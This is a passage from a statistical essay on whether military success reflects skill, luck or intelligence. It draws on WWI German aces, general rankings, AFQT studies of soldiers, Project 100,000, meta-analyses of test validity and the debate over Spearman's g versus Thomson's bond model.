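Alexander's opponent in this exchange also raised survivorship bias, the mistake of judging by the cases that remain after the failures have disappeared. Investment companies start many funds and later advertise the ones with the best results. If 1,024 funds each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 32 of them will beat it five years running. An investor who sees only those 32 will think their managers are very skilled.

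Luck alone can produce an impressive record in war. If sixteen generals of identical ability fought a knockout tournament, one of them would have to win four battles in a row. His biographer would probably still find reasons why he, rather than another general, had won.

This doesn't mean that every famous general was just lucky. We can still apply the calculation above to a general we have heard of only because he won, if we start with the share of skilled people among all the generals who set out, not just among those with biographies.

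Military historians usually judge commanders by more than the number of their victories. In *Great Commanders*, a collection published by the US Army, Gabel and Willbanks (2012) say that victories over inept opponents, or through overwhelming numbers, seldom earn much admiration. They consider it futile to compare commanders from different times and places with a scorecard, and write that great commanders usually achieve something unexpected or unprecedented. Discounting victories won against weak opponents or with far larger armies is sensible, but looking for unexpected results also tends to pick out commanders who were unusually lucky.

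To estimate how common skill is, we need records of many people who attempted the same thing, including those who failed immediately.

### German fighter pilots

*Theory of aces*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, uses lists of the victories and casualties of 2,894 German fighter pilots of the First World War. An ace is a pilot with at least five victories. Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", had the most, with 80. If each fight had been a coin toss, his chance of winning 80 in a row would have been about 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>, so it seems that luck can't explain his record.

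But the odds in these fights were far from even. The authorities credited German pilots with 6,759 victories, while only 810 German pilots were killed in action, died of their wounds or were captured. Simkin and Roychowdhury suggest several reasons for the gap. Two or three pilots sometimes got credit for the same aircraft. German fighters often attacked planes with weaker guns. They also fought mostly over their own side of the front, where a German who came down could return to his squadron but an Allied pilot was taken prisoner. The Germans may also have been better pilots.

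The reason for the gap makes little difference if we only compare the German pilots with one another. The Germans lost 10.7% of the 7,569 fights that ended in a credited victory or a defeat. A pilot with that defeat rate has about 1 chance in 8,500 of winning 80 fights in a row. If all 2,894 pilots were equally able and fought until they lost, there would be a 29% chance that at least one would reach 80 victories.

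This figure is too high, because most pilots did not fight until they lost. If they had, they would have won about 24,000 victories in total, more than three times as many as the authorities credited. To match the credited total, we can suppose that 810 equally able pilots fought until they lost and the others never fought. The chance that one of them would reach 80 victories is then about 9%.

The stronger evidence against equal ability is that the defeat rate fell over successive fights instead of staying at 10.7%. It was about 25% in a pilot's first recorded fight and 7% in his fifth, and it levelled off at around 3% after about ten fights.

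Selection can cause such a fall in the defeat rate even if no pilot improves. If half of 1,000 pilots lose 50% of their fights and the other half lose 10%, then 250 weak pilots and 50 strong ones are shot down in the first fight, which is 30% of the total. The 700 survivors include 450 strong pilots, so the defeat rate falls to 24% in the second fight and 13% by the fifth.

The defeat rate would also fall if all pilots started out equally bad and improved with practice. We can't check whether individual pilots lost less often as they gained experience, because a pilot's first defeat was also his last recorded fight. Simkin and Roychowdhury accept that both selection and learning played a part, and that they cannot tell from their data how much each contributed.

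They then assumed, to make the problem manageable, that each pilot had a fixed defeat rate, $r$, which never changed. Under this assumption, the average defeat rate in the $n$-th fight is:

$$D_n = 1 - \frac{W_n}{W_{n-1}}$$

Here $W_n$ is the share of pilots who would win their first $n$ fights if they all kept fighting. A pilot with defeat rate $r$ has a $(1-r)^n$ chance of doing so, and $W_n$ is the average of that chance over all the pilots at the start. The formula extends the imaginary example above from two grades of pilot to many. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked for a mix of defeat rates that would make the actual records likely, favoring smooth distributions over jagged ones. They then used this mix to estimate individual pilots' defeat rates. Richthofen's most likely rate was 2.5%, and about 27% of pilots had a rate at least that low.

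### Were the aces just lucky?

Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that the top aces got their scores mostly by luck, but their estimates leave a lot of room for skill. A pilot who loses 25% of his recorded fights, the average for a first fight, has about 1 chance in 10 billion of winning 80 in a row. The chance rises to 1 in 8,500 at the overall average loss rate of 10.7%, and to about 1 in 8 at Richthofen's 2.5%. So Richthofen probably needed some luck, but he was about a thousand times more likely than an average pilot to win 80 in a row.

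Luck matters much more when we compare the best pilots with one another. Suppose every pilot in a group has a 2.5% chance of losing each fight and keeps fighting until he loses. About a quarter will lose within their first eleven fights, and about an eighth will reach 80 victories. A historian who looked only at the scores would see a few geniuses and many moderately good pilots, though all were equally able.

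Something else must have held most of the good pilots back. If 27% of the 2,894 had a defeat rate of 2.5% or lower, and all of them had kept fighting, roughly a hundred or more would have reached 80 victories, but only Richthofen did. Many pilots joined shortly before the war ended, and more than 800 neither scored a victory nor got hurt. Some of them did not look for a fight. A pilot's eagerness to fight affects his score, but it is neither luck nor the ability that Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated, which concerns only how his decisive fights ended.

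They also argue that, because they ignored learning, they have probably exaggerated how much pilots differed in *innate* ability. This is true, but a pilot who wins because he has learned to fight well still wins by skill, so it doesn't matter here whether he was born with it.

The scores may not be entirely accurate either. When two pilots claimed the same aircraft, the one with the higher rank or score sometimes got the credit. One sergeant-major lost a victory to a lieutenant who had also claimed it. If this had happened often, an early lead would have helped a pilot get credit for later victories, however well he flew. Simkin and Roychowdhury found no evidence that the practice was widespread.

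An earlier paper found that a pilot's fame, as measured by Google hits, grows exponentially with his number of victories. A pilot who gets a few extra victories by luck therefore becomes much more famous. This is a good reason to be suspicious when our main evidence that a field rewards genius is its most famous people.

### Wins above replacement

Nobody can analyse generals quite like this, because a defeated general often fights again, and few generals fight enough battles to reveal a defeat rate of 3%. *The 10 best generals of all time, determined by statistical analysis* (Stilwell, 2021) describes how the data scientist Ethan Arsht used a method from baseball instead. He collected data on 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia and calculated each general's "wins above replacement", which compares the general's results with what a replacement would have achieved in the same circumstances.

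At Borodino in 1812, Napoleon had slightly more men than the Russian commander, Mikhail Kutuzov. In Arsht's model, a replacement for Napoleon would have had about a 51% chance of winning with those numbers. Napoleon won, so he gets credit for the remaining 0.49 of a win, and Kutuzov gets −0.49. If Napoleon's army had been so large that a replacement was almost certain to win, he would have received almost no credit. A general's total is the sum of his scores from all his battles.

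Napoleon ranks first by a wide margin, with more than 16 wins above replacement from 43 battles. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this. If all 43 battles had been even, he would have needed about 38 victories to get that score, and a general whose battles were decided by coin tosses would win at least that many in about one in 8 million careers of that length.

Adding up the scores favours generals who fought many battles. Alexander the Great has the highest average score per battle in the top ten, but he ranks tenth because the data include only nine of his battles. The total therefore depends on how much a general achieved, and is a poor guide to how good he was in any one battle.

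The ranking adjusts for the number of men on each side, but it has no comparable adjustment for their training, their supplies, the ground, the general's subordinates or the opposing commander's skill. It also leaves out strategy. A general who inherits an excellent army will therefore look better than he is. Napoleon's score is unlikely to be pure luck, but his soldiers might still deserve part of the credit.

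Robert E. Lee gets a negative score, meaning he did worse than the model predicts for a replacement general with the same number of troops. Ulysses S. Grant, who defeated him, ranks seventh. This counts against explaining Lee's victories by his brilliance, although an admirer could reply that the model doesn't account for how hungry his soldiers were by the end of the war.

The choice of data also makes a big difference. An amateur analysis, *CDB90 Historical Battle Database*, covers 660 engagements between 1600 and 1973. It includes 6 battles for the Duke of Wellington, compared with Arsht's 18, and 25 for Napoleon, compared with Arsht's 43. Wellington won all six, but his estimated win rate is 84% because the analysis adds the equivalent of five imaginary battles, won at a rate of 65%, to every general's record. This lowers Wellington's estimate a lot because he has only six real battles,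 while Napoleon's barely changes.

This is a sensible way to treat short records, but its results depend on the choice of imaginary battles. With a 50% win rate in those battles, Wellington would drop to 77%. A rate of 65% is too high for commanders in general, since every decisive battle has a loser as well as a winner, though it may suit a list of well-known ones.

### Predicting who wins

A ranking is based on finished careers. If generals differ in skill, their earlier records should also help to predict the result of their next battle. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested this in a 1980 study of land battles, which he summarises in *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of his own papers. He looked at the general's age, experience, previous victories and willingness to attack, among other traits, and at features of the situation, such as army size, whether the army was defending its home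 and whether it had a divided command.

Across 326 battles, Simonton could identify the winner 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, from four facts: the general's years of experience, his winning streaks, his willingness to take the offensive, and whether command was divided. For 205 battles, he also tried to explain which side killed more of the enemy than it lost, but the general's number of past victories, army size, divided command and the date together explained only 18% of the variation.

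Facts about the general were more useful for predicting victory, and facts about the situation were more useful for predicting casualties. A winning streak that helps predict the next battle, much like a chess rating, is better evidence of skill than a list of wins, because the streak comes before the battle. But a general on a winning streak often still has the army that won the earlier battles, so some of his apparent skill may be his soldiers'.

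Willingness to attack is also difficult to interpret. Bold generals may win more often because attacking works, or because they attack mainly when they already expect to win. Concern for their careers can also affect the decision. *Rulers and generals* presents a mathematical model in which rulers judge a general's competence by the results of his battles. In the model, a general who expects severe punishment if he loses his command may ignore information about whether it is a good time to attack, so his record reflects his fear of the ruler as well as his judgement.

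In 1979, Simonton also studied Napoleon and his contemporaries to compare two old theories of history. Thomas Carlyle thought that great men make history, while Leo Tolstoy thought that the circumstances of their age carry them along. Simonton found that both the individual and the circumstances explained a significant part of military success in the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars, and he gave the two theories equal credit.

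The historian Cathal Nolan (2019), in *Do Generals Matter?*, is closer to Tolstoy's view. While writing a book on how countries win and lose wars, he concluded that generals matter far less than people usually think. This is compatible with Simonton's results, because a general can be good at winning battles in a war that his country loses anyway.

### The general or the army

To separate a commander's effect from that of his troops, we would like to see the same troops under different commanders, as when Ana and Ben swapped depots. Armies do change generals, but usually after defeats, which biases the comparison. Suppose that all generals are equal and a king dismisses any general who loses three battles in a row. Each new general will win about half his battles, so the king will see a great improvement on the predecessor's last three and wrongly credit his choice of general.

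In *Frontline leaders are disappearing. The Civil War shows why that's a problem*, the newspaper columnist Andrew Van Dam (2026) asks whether an army with excellent captains and mediocre generals would be better than one with a brilliant general and bad captains. We couldn't tell from a list of victories which of the two armies had won them.

Captains are much easier to study than generals because there were so many of them. Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich (2025), in *Frontline Leadership*, used data on 2.2 million Union soldiers in the American Civil War to follow captains and their companies of about a hundred men week by week. They used only weeks without combat to estimate how much each captain contributed to holding his company together, measured by how many men deserted.

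This evidence of a captain's ability comes from outside the battles that his ability might help to explain. The army could still have given the best captains to the best companies, which would make the captains look responsible for strengths the companies already had. Ferrara and colleagues checked this and found that neither a company's earlier performance nor the captains' observable characteristics before the war determined who got which company.

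Some captains were better than others. According to the University of Warwick's *What makes an effective leader?*, a summary of the research, captains improved somewhat with experience, but inherent ability mattered more. The better captains also earned more as civilians after the war, so whatever made them good at commanding soldiers was useful in other work too.

The better captains were also more likely to die in battle, probably because they led from the front. Their deaths removed some of the best captains from the record, whereas the most capable German pilots tended to survive and remain in it. A historian who studied only captains with long careers would underestimate how good captains could be.

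These results make it hard to argue that commanders are interchangeable, at least at the level of a captain, but they don't show that the better commanders were more intelligent. Soldiers may stay with a captain because he is brave, fair or good at finding food, and the deaths of the better captains suggest that courage was one reason. Simonton's winning streaks don't show greater intelligence either, since a general could keep winning through careful planning or long practice at one kind of battle. If Napoleon had won a thousand evenly matched battles, each with a different army, that would show that he was extraordinarily good at winning battles, but not whether general intelligence was the reason.

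## Intelligence measured apart from the victory

A mental test taken years before a battle can avoid circular reasoning, because nobody could have inferred the score from the victory. But a score and later success can go together for other reasons. A good school may have taught a recruit both the arithmetic on the test and the habit of reading manuals carefully. His parents may have paid for the school and also known the colonel. The army may have given high scorers longer training and newer equipment because of their scores, and they would then do better even if the ability behind the score were useless in the job. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by comparing people who do the same job with the same equipment, but this leaves out anyone who scored too low to get the job.

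### Tank crews

Most of the evidence about soldiers uses scores from the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT). As War on the Rocks, a website about defence, points out, the AFQT has not been a separate test since 1972. The military now calculates the score from parts of the ASVAB, a longer set of tests that American recruits take before they enlist. The score is a percentile, so a recruit who scores 60 did better than about 60% of young Americans. Category I covers scores of 93 and above, II covers 65 to 92, IIIA 50 to 64, IIIB 31 to 49, and IV 10 to 30. The law bars anyone who scores below 10 from enlisting.

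Recruits need reading and arithmetic to do well on the AFQT, and they learned both at school. A 2005 review by Jennifer Kavanagh for RAND, an American research institute, therefore goes too far in treating the test as a measure of innate ability.

AFHRL (1990), a review from the US Air Force's personnel research laboratory, concluded that the scores predict recruits' grades at technical school, the time they take to finish self-paced courses, their chance of leaving during their first term, and their performance on experimental tests of the job. Coursework is more like a written test than hitting targets with a tank gun is, so it isn't very surprising that the scores predict grades.

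In *Are Smart Tankers Better?* (1986), Scribner, Smith, Baldwin and Phillips related American tank crews' scores on a standard firing course to the AFQT scores of each crew's gunner and commander. They used a sample of 1,131 from January to June 1984 and controlled for the model of tank and the two men's education, race and experience. In their equation, the crew's score is proportional to the gunner's AFQT percentile raised to the power 0.205 and the commander's raised to the power 0.149. Replacing a gunner at the 20th percentile with one at the 60th triples the percentile, so the crew should score about 25% more (3^0.205 ≈ 1.25). The same change in the commander should add about 18%. RAND's review gives larger gains, 34% and 20%, but these don't fit the coefficients it prints.

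The Congressional Budget Office's *Quality Soldiers* (1986) reports what Army analysts predicted from this research for two models of tank, the old M-60 and the new M-1. They expressed the results as "tank-equivalent kills":

| Gunner and commander both in | M-60 | M-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Category I | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| Category IIIB | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| Category IV | 5.8 | 10.7 |

The best crews should score almost 80% more than the worst on the M-60 but only 20% more on the M-1, probably because the newer tank did more of the crew's work. The tank also mattered more than the crew, since a category IV crew in an M-1 should outscore a category I crew in an M-60. If those two crews fought and the M-1 won, the less intelligent crew would have won, so its intelligence would not explain the victory.

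The firing course comes much closer to a fair comparison than a battle does, because the crews all faced a standard set of targets. But the gunners were not assigned at random. If sergeants gave the gunner's seat to their most motivated men, and motivated men had also tried harder on the AFQT, some of the apparent effect of intelligence would be an effect of motivation, which Scribner and colleagues did not measure.

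Abilities other than intelligence, as the AFQT measures it, were also useful. In another study of tank gunnery, the U.S. Army Research Institute found that spatial ability and psychomotor ability, which includes hand-eye coordination, were strong predictors of performance.

### Missile operators and signallers

A simulator makes the comparison fairer still, because every operator can face the same attack with the same weapons. *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators* (Orvis, Childress and Polich, 1992) reports simulator tests of 315 soldiers, 218 from serving units and 97 who were finishing their training. According to the predictions in RAND's review, an operator from category I would shoot down 53 of 78 hostile aircraft, and one from category IV would shoot down 42. The sites they were defending would take 10 of a possible 28 hits under the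 category I operator and 14 under the category IV operator.

Orvis and colleagues found that moving up one AFQT category improved performance at least as much as another year of experience. In a scenario that mixed several kinds of defence, a gain of 20 percentile points improved an operator's protection of his sites by about 0.24 standard deviations, compared with about 0.20 for a year of experience. In a larger scenario with a whole battalion, however, high scorers shot down more aircraft but were not clearly better at protecting their sites or saving missiles.

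However, soldiers usually fight in teams, and a team's success might depend on its best or worst member. Winkler, Fernandez and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators*, tested more than 300 teams of three soldiers who had to get a communications system working within a time limit. The researchers formed the teams at random, so sergeants could not group the soldiers they preferred. They estimated that a team from a serving unit had a 63% chance of success if its average aptitude score was in the middle of category IIIA, and a 47% chance if it was in the middle of IIIB. For teams fresh from training, the chances were 40% and 25%. A team's average score predicted success better than its highest or lowest score did.

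Even here, the researchers could randomize soldiers' teams but not their intelligence, so a team with high average intelligence might also have had better schooling.

The difference in job performance between high and low scorers can be small. The National Research Council's *Modeling Cost and Performance for Military Enlistment* (1994) describes how the American armed forces developed hands-on tests for many jobs during the 1980s to compare performance with enlistment scores. RAND's review includes results for four Air Force jobs, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 10. Airmen who scored in the top half of the AFQT beat the others by 1.5 to 5 points on average, so the two groups overlapped a great deal. In one job, among airmen with more than three years' experience, the low scorers did about 6 points better, though this comparison involved few people.

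Experience might close the gap altogether. *Quality Soldiers* describes job tests in which soldiers from the low categories learned the same skills more slowly but had roughly caught up after five years. However, the weakest soldiers may have left by then, just as the weakest German pilots dropped out of the records of air combat. Other research in the same report suggests that high scorers gain more from experience. This uncertainty matters for generals, who usually have decades of service by the time they command an army.

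Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek complain in *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality* that the armed forces have learned little from half a century of research about which personal attributes make service members perform better. That seems a bit harsh on the studies of gunners and signallers, but those studies measured a few well-defined tasks, and none measured how a unit performed in a real war.

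### Project 100,000

The studies so far compare soldiers the military accepted under its normal standards. In October 1966, during the Vietnam War, the Department of Defense began accepting men it would previously have rejected, under a programme called Project 100,000. Bateman writes in a dissertation on the programme that the department cut the minimum AFQT score from 31 to 10 and took in about 346,000 of these "New Standards" men by December 1971. UNO Digital Humanities Projects' *Project 100,000* gives the number as 354,000.

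The Department of Defense's *Project One Hundred Thousand* (1968) compared them with a control group of men who had met the old standards:

| | New Standards men | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Completed basic training | 96% | 98% |
| Failed a course in a military skill | 10% | 4% |
| Reached the Army grade of E-4 within 15–18 months | 47% | 64% |
| Had finished high school | 43% | 76% |
| Median reading level, by school grade | 6.1 | 10.9 |
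| Were not white | 40% | 9% |

The New Standards men did worse in training and won fewer promotions than the control group. But they also had less schooling, and far more of them belonged to racial minorities at a time when prejudice could easily affect a promotion. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to intelligence.

The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of outcome. Almost everyone completes basic training, so completing it is a weak measure of ability, and the New Standards men got extra help if they needed it. The Department of Defense reported that supervisors rated more than 90% of the Army's New Standards men "excellent" in conduct and efficiency. It gave no figure for the control group, and a rating that nearly everyone receives barely distinguishes one soldier from another. The department was also reporting on its own programme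 and had reason to make it look good.

According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Project 100,000*, New Standards men in Vietnam died at twice the rate of American forces as a whole. The military also gave a larger share of them combat jobs. UNO Digital Humanities Projects puts that share at 37%, compared with 22% of the control group. If only men in combat jobs died, and all of them ran the same risk, this difference alone would make the death rate 1.7 times as high. The Department of Defense's figures from 1968, 38% and 30%, would make it only 1.3 times as high. Depending on which figures are right, the assignments explain either most of the extra deaths or less than half of them. Ability, worse training or more dangerous posts could explain the rest.

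Dawson, in *The Impact of Project 100,000 on the Marine Corps*, found that New Standards men were more likely to need remedial teaching or to fail basic training, but denied that they hampered combat operations. This is compatible with the rest of the evidence, since a low score can make a man slower and more expensive to train without making his company lose.

### How strong is the link at work?

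Civilian employers have run many more studies of this kind, usually by comparing workers' scores on a mental test with their supervisors' ratings. In the most famous summary, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. The figure rose with the job's complexity, from 0.23 in unskilled work to 0.58 in professional and managerial work.

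These numbers are much higher than the correlations researchers observed among workers because Schmidt and Hunter made two corrections. The first was for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and random error in the ratings makes any real link look weaker. The second was for restricted range, and it has caused a serious dispute.

Suppose the correlation between score and performance among all applicants would be 0.5, and a firm hires only the half with the best scores. Among the people it hires, the correlation will be only about 0.33. The weak applicants might have shown how much the ability matters, but they never got the chance to do the job badly. We can estimate the original correlation with this formula:

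$$r_c = \frac{rU}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(U^2 - 1)}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation among the workers, $U$ is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the workers' scores, and $r_c$ is the corrected correlation. In this example $U$ is about 1.66, and the formula turns 0.33 back into 0.5.

The formula gives the right answer only if the value of $U$ is right. Suppose a second firm hires people without regard to ability and gives them the test years later. Its workers' scores vary about as much as its applicants' did, so a correlation of 0.33 among the workers needs no correction. A researcher who has no data on the applicants and borrows the first firm's value of 1.66 will wrongly raise the correlation to 0.5.

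In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens argued that earlier researchers had often made this mistake. Many of the original studies had tested people already in the job, whose range of scores was probably not very restricted. Sackett and his colleagues lowered the estimate for mental ability to 0.31. In 2024, Sackett and another group of colleagues looked only at studies from this century and got 0.22, or 0.16 before any correction.

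In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that range restriction can be substantial even when a firm doesn't use the test. An employer who asks for a degree, or prefers people who interview well, will tend to turn away people who would have scored badly. Leaving out the correction will therefore sometimes make the estimate too low. But the old figure of about 0.5 depends on a large correction that researchers often couldn't check against the actual applicants' scores, so relying on that figure seems unwise.

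A correlation is easier to picture as a bet. Pick two people at random and guess that the one with the higher score will perform better. If scores and performance both follow bell curves and are related in the usual way, the chance of being right is:

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

with the angle in radians.

| Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
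| 0.22 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 80% |

Even on the older, higher estimate, the lower scorer does better in a third of the pairs. Odds like these can help an employer who hires hundreds of people a lot, but they are much less useful to a historian explaining why one particular man beat another, unless the two men's scores were very far apart.

### Leaders

According to War on the Rocks, people have assumed since the First World War that officers with higher intelligence scores do better, and have "occasionally shown" it. There is more evidence about leaders in general.

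Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and Leadership*, combined 151 samples and found a correlation between intelligence and leadership of 0.21 before correcting for restricted range and 0.27 after. At 0.27, the more intelligent of two people is the better leader about 59% of the time. They described the relationship as considerably weaker than researchers had thought.

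Some of their samples used written tests, while others used people's judgements of how intelligent the leader was. The judgements correlated with leadership more strongly than the test scores did. One likely reason is that people who see someone in charge, or see his group doing well, conclude that he must be clever. The claim about Lee involves the same circular reasoning, which can inflate the correlation between judged intelligence and leadership.

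More intelligence may not always help a leader. For *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton gave a short intelligence test to 379 middle managers in private companies and asked colleagues to rate the managers' leadership. The ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. Simonton had predicted a peak near this score decades earlier, on the theory that people struggle to follow a leader who is much cleverer than they are.

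The result is more convincing because the prediction came first. But the ratings measured how the managers came across, not what their teams achieved. A general with an IQ of 140 might confuse his staff and still choose the right place to attack, so this study does not show that very intelligent commanders lose more battles.

### IQs for the dead

Catharine Cox, a psychologist at Stanford University, studied 301 eminent people born between 1450 and 1850, including Napoleon and other soldiers, for *The Early Mental Traits of Three Hundred Geniuses* (1926). None of them had taken an IQ test, so she collected what biographers had recorded about their early lives, such as when they learned to read, what they wrote and how they did at school. Raters then estimated two IQs for each person, one from evidence up to age 17 and the other from evidence up to age 26. The soldiers ranked lowest of all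 the groups, well below the philosophers.

The second estimate is poor evidence that intelligence explains a person's victories if that person started winning early. Napoleon was 24 when he made his name at the siege of Toulon and 26 when he put down a royalist rising in Paris. If a rater counts these successes towards his IQ, a historian can't use that IQ to explain them.

The first estimate is more independent because the childhood came before the victories, but the records of it were often written afterward. The story that young Napoleon directed a snowball fight at school like a battle comes from people who wrote after he became famous, and nobody collected such stories about boys who remained obscure. School records from the time are much better evidence because his later victories could not have influenced them. In 1785, at the age of 16, Napoleon passed the artillery examination after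 an unusually short period of study, placing 42nd out of 58.

Cox also noticed that raters gave lower IQs to people whose childhoods were poorly documented, and she adjusted the figures upwards to compensate. The low estimates for soldiers may therefore reflect gaps in their biographies as much as their intelligence. Early writing, such as Latin verses composed at the age of eight, gave raters better evidence for estimating IQ than a childhood talent for organising friends.

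Cox's estimates are reasonable evidence that most famous people seemed bright when they were young. They can't show how much this contributed to their success, because she didn't study equally bright people who remained obscure. An estimate for a particular commander is only as reliable as the documents it is based on, and reading those documents is usually more informative.

### The West Point class lists

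Scott Alexander suggests looking at Lee's grades at West Point. This helps because the academy ranked its cadets long before the Civil War, when nobody knew which of them would command armies.

| Commander | Rank at graduation | Record in the Civil War |
|---|---|---|
| Robert E. Lee | 2nd of 46, in 1829 | Beat larger armies several times, surrendered in 1865 |
| George McClellan | 2nd of 59, in 1846 | Trained a large Union army well but failed to take Richmond, and Lincoln removed him in 1862 |
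| Thomas "Stonewall" Jackson | 17th of 59, in 1846 | Beat several Union forces in the Shenandoah Valley in 1862, died in 1863 |
| Ulysses S. Grant | 21st of 39, in 1843 | Captured three Confederate armies, including Lee's |

There is independent evidence that Lee was able, at least in the subjects West Point taught, which were mainly mathematics, science and engineering. The class ranking also counted conduct, and Lee got through four years without a demerit, which may reflect his self-control more than his intelligence. Jackson arrived with very little schooling and climbed the ranking every year, so his final rank probably understates how quickly he learned.

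Even if intelligence helps generals win wars, we should expect the table to include two or three cases in which the lower-ranked man was the better general. If class rank and generalship had a correlation of 0.3, this would happen in about 40% of pairs. For example, Grant, who graduated in the lower half of his class, beat Lee, who had come second in his. Jackson did far more with a small army than his classmate McClellan did with a large one.

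A perfect match between rank and record wouldn't have proved much either. Four men can finish in 24 different orders, so chance alone would produce a perfect match one time in 24, even if we could agree on how to rank their records. We also chose these four because they are famous, and all of them had got into West Point and passed four years of examinations, which narrows the range of ability among them. To have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, a historian would need about 85 officers, chosen without regard to their success, and a fair way to score their campaigns.

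The class lists are more useful for comparing a single pair of generals. In the summer of 1862, Lee drove McClellan's army away from Richmond in a week of fighting. Both men had graduated second in their classes long before the battle, so their ranks don't support the claim that Lee won because he was more intelligent.

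## Whether the ability behind success is general

Even a commander who wins through ability may owe little of that ability to general intelligence. He may have a specific skill, such as judging terrain, that he learned over years of soldiering. He may also rely on knowledge that earlier people worked out, such as how to dig trenches or read a map.

If general intelligence explains a person's success, that success should carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and the person should learn faster than others who get the same amount of practice. Practice has to be equal because an experienced person will beat a clever beginner at almost anything.

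The careers of Grant and McClellan are some evidence against the view that the ability behind success is general. Before the Civil War, Grant failed at farming and at selling real estate and ended up working in his father's leather business, while McClellan became vice-president of a railway. Judging by their civilian careers, people would have wrongly expected McClellan to be the better general. The evidence is weak because it covers only two careers, and a farm can fail because of bad weather or a lack of money.

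The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman describes a more systematic test in Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* He and his colleagues gave people 70 problems about whether someone had broken a rule. Some rules were arbitrary, such as that diet soda has to be in a purple container. Others concerned physical danger, or deals in which one side might cheat. People solved far more of the problems about danger and cheating than about arbitrary rules, but accuracy on all three kinds correlated with *g*, the general factor in mental test scores.

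### One factor behind many tests

Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at rotating shapes in her head, though the two tasks seem to have little in common. The British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that both scores depend on *g*. In the simplest version of his model, each score has two parts:

$$x = \lambda g + s$$

- $x$ is a person's score on one test, and $g$ is her level of the general factor. Both are in standard deviations above or below the average.
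- $\lambda$ is the test's loading, which shows how strongly the score depends on $g$.
- $s$ is the part specific to that test, including luck on the day. The model assumes that it is unrelated to $g$ and to the specific parts of other tests.

Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on *g* and a rotation test has one of 0.6. People who are one standard deviation above average on *g* will average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in vocabulary and 0.6 in rotation. Since *g* is all the two scores have in common, their correlation is the product of the loadings, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

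Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that *g* accounts for. That share is 64% for vocabulary and 36% for rotation, so most of the variation in rotation scores would come from something other than *g*.

Spearman's model turned out to be too simple. Two verbal tests usually correlate more strongly than *g* alone would imply, so later psychologists added narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in intelligence test scores. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi puts the typical figure at about a third.

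Nobody seriously disputes that *g* exists as a statistic, because the algebra guarantees a general factor whenever all the correlations among a set of tests are positive. But this doesn't show whether anything in a person's head corresponds to that factor. Shalizi applied the same kind of analysis to ten measurements of car models and found a leading factor that rose with price, weight, length and engine size. The factor basically measured the size of the car, and a high score on it doesn't explain why a car has a long wheelbase.

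Kovacs and Conway (2019) think many psychologists have made a similar mistake about intelligence. They say *g* accounts for the correlations statistically, which creates the illusion of a psychological explanation.

### The same correlation without a single cause

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how Spearman's pattern could arise without a general factor. He supposed that the mind has a very large number of small abilities, later called "bonds", and that each test draws on some of them at random. In his model the bonds are independent, so a person who has one is no more or less likely to have another.

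Suppose there are 10,000 bonds. The vocabulary test uses 64% of them, or 6,400, and the rotation test uses 36%, or 3,600. On average, 64% of the 3,600 will also be among the 6,400, so the tests share 2,304 bonds. If each score is the sum of the bonds it uses, and all bonds vary equally from person to person, the correlation is:

$$r = \frac{2304}{\sqrt{6400 \times 3600}} = \frac{2304}{4800} = 0.48$$

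The one-factor model gave the same result. In general, the correlation is the square root of the product of the two shares, so the square root of each share acts as a loading. *Measuring mental capacity*, a 2013 paper by Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, though they describe the brain in radically different ways.

Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's model with 1,000 people, 11 tests and 2,766 unrelated abilities. A single factor described 48% of the variation in the scores. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times, the average was 29%. He compares the usual argument for *g* to reading the time from a stopped watch, which may happen to be right but is no evidence of the time. He also admits that his simulated scores fit a single factor better than real test scores do, since real scores fail the statistical check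 that his passed.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reviews other objections to Thomson's model from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two leading defenders of *g*. The model suggests that complicated tests should have the highest loadings because they use the most bonds, but some very narrow tests also have high loadings. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards seem closely related, yet scores on the two tasks often correlate only modestly.

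In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman by arguing that each of Thomson's bonds is a small piece of general ability, because any bond can, in principle, add points on any test. Tredoux thinks Thomson merely replaced one *g* with "a gaggle of little gs".

The arithmetic partly supports him. The total of a person's 10,000 bonds correlates at 0.8 with her vocabulary score and 0.6 with her rotation score, just as *g* did. But the total doesn't cause the scores. If a tutor strengthened a thousand bonds that the rotation test never uses, the pupil's total would rise but her rotation score would stay the same. If *g* were a single cause of both scores, raising it would raise both.

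### Abilities that help one another grow

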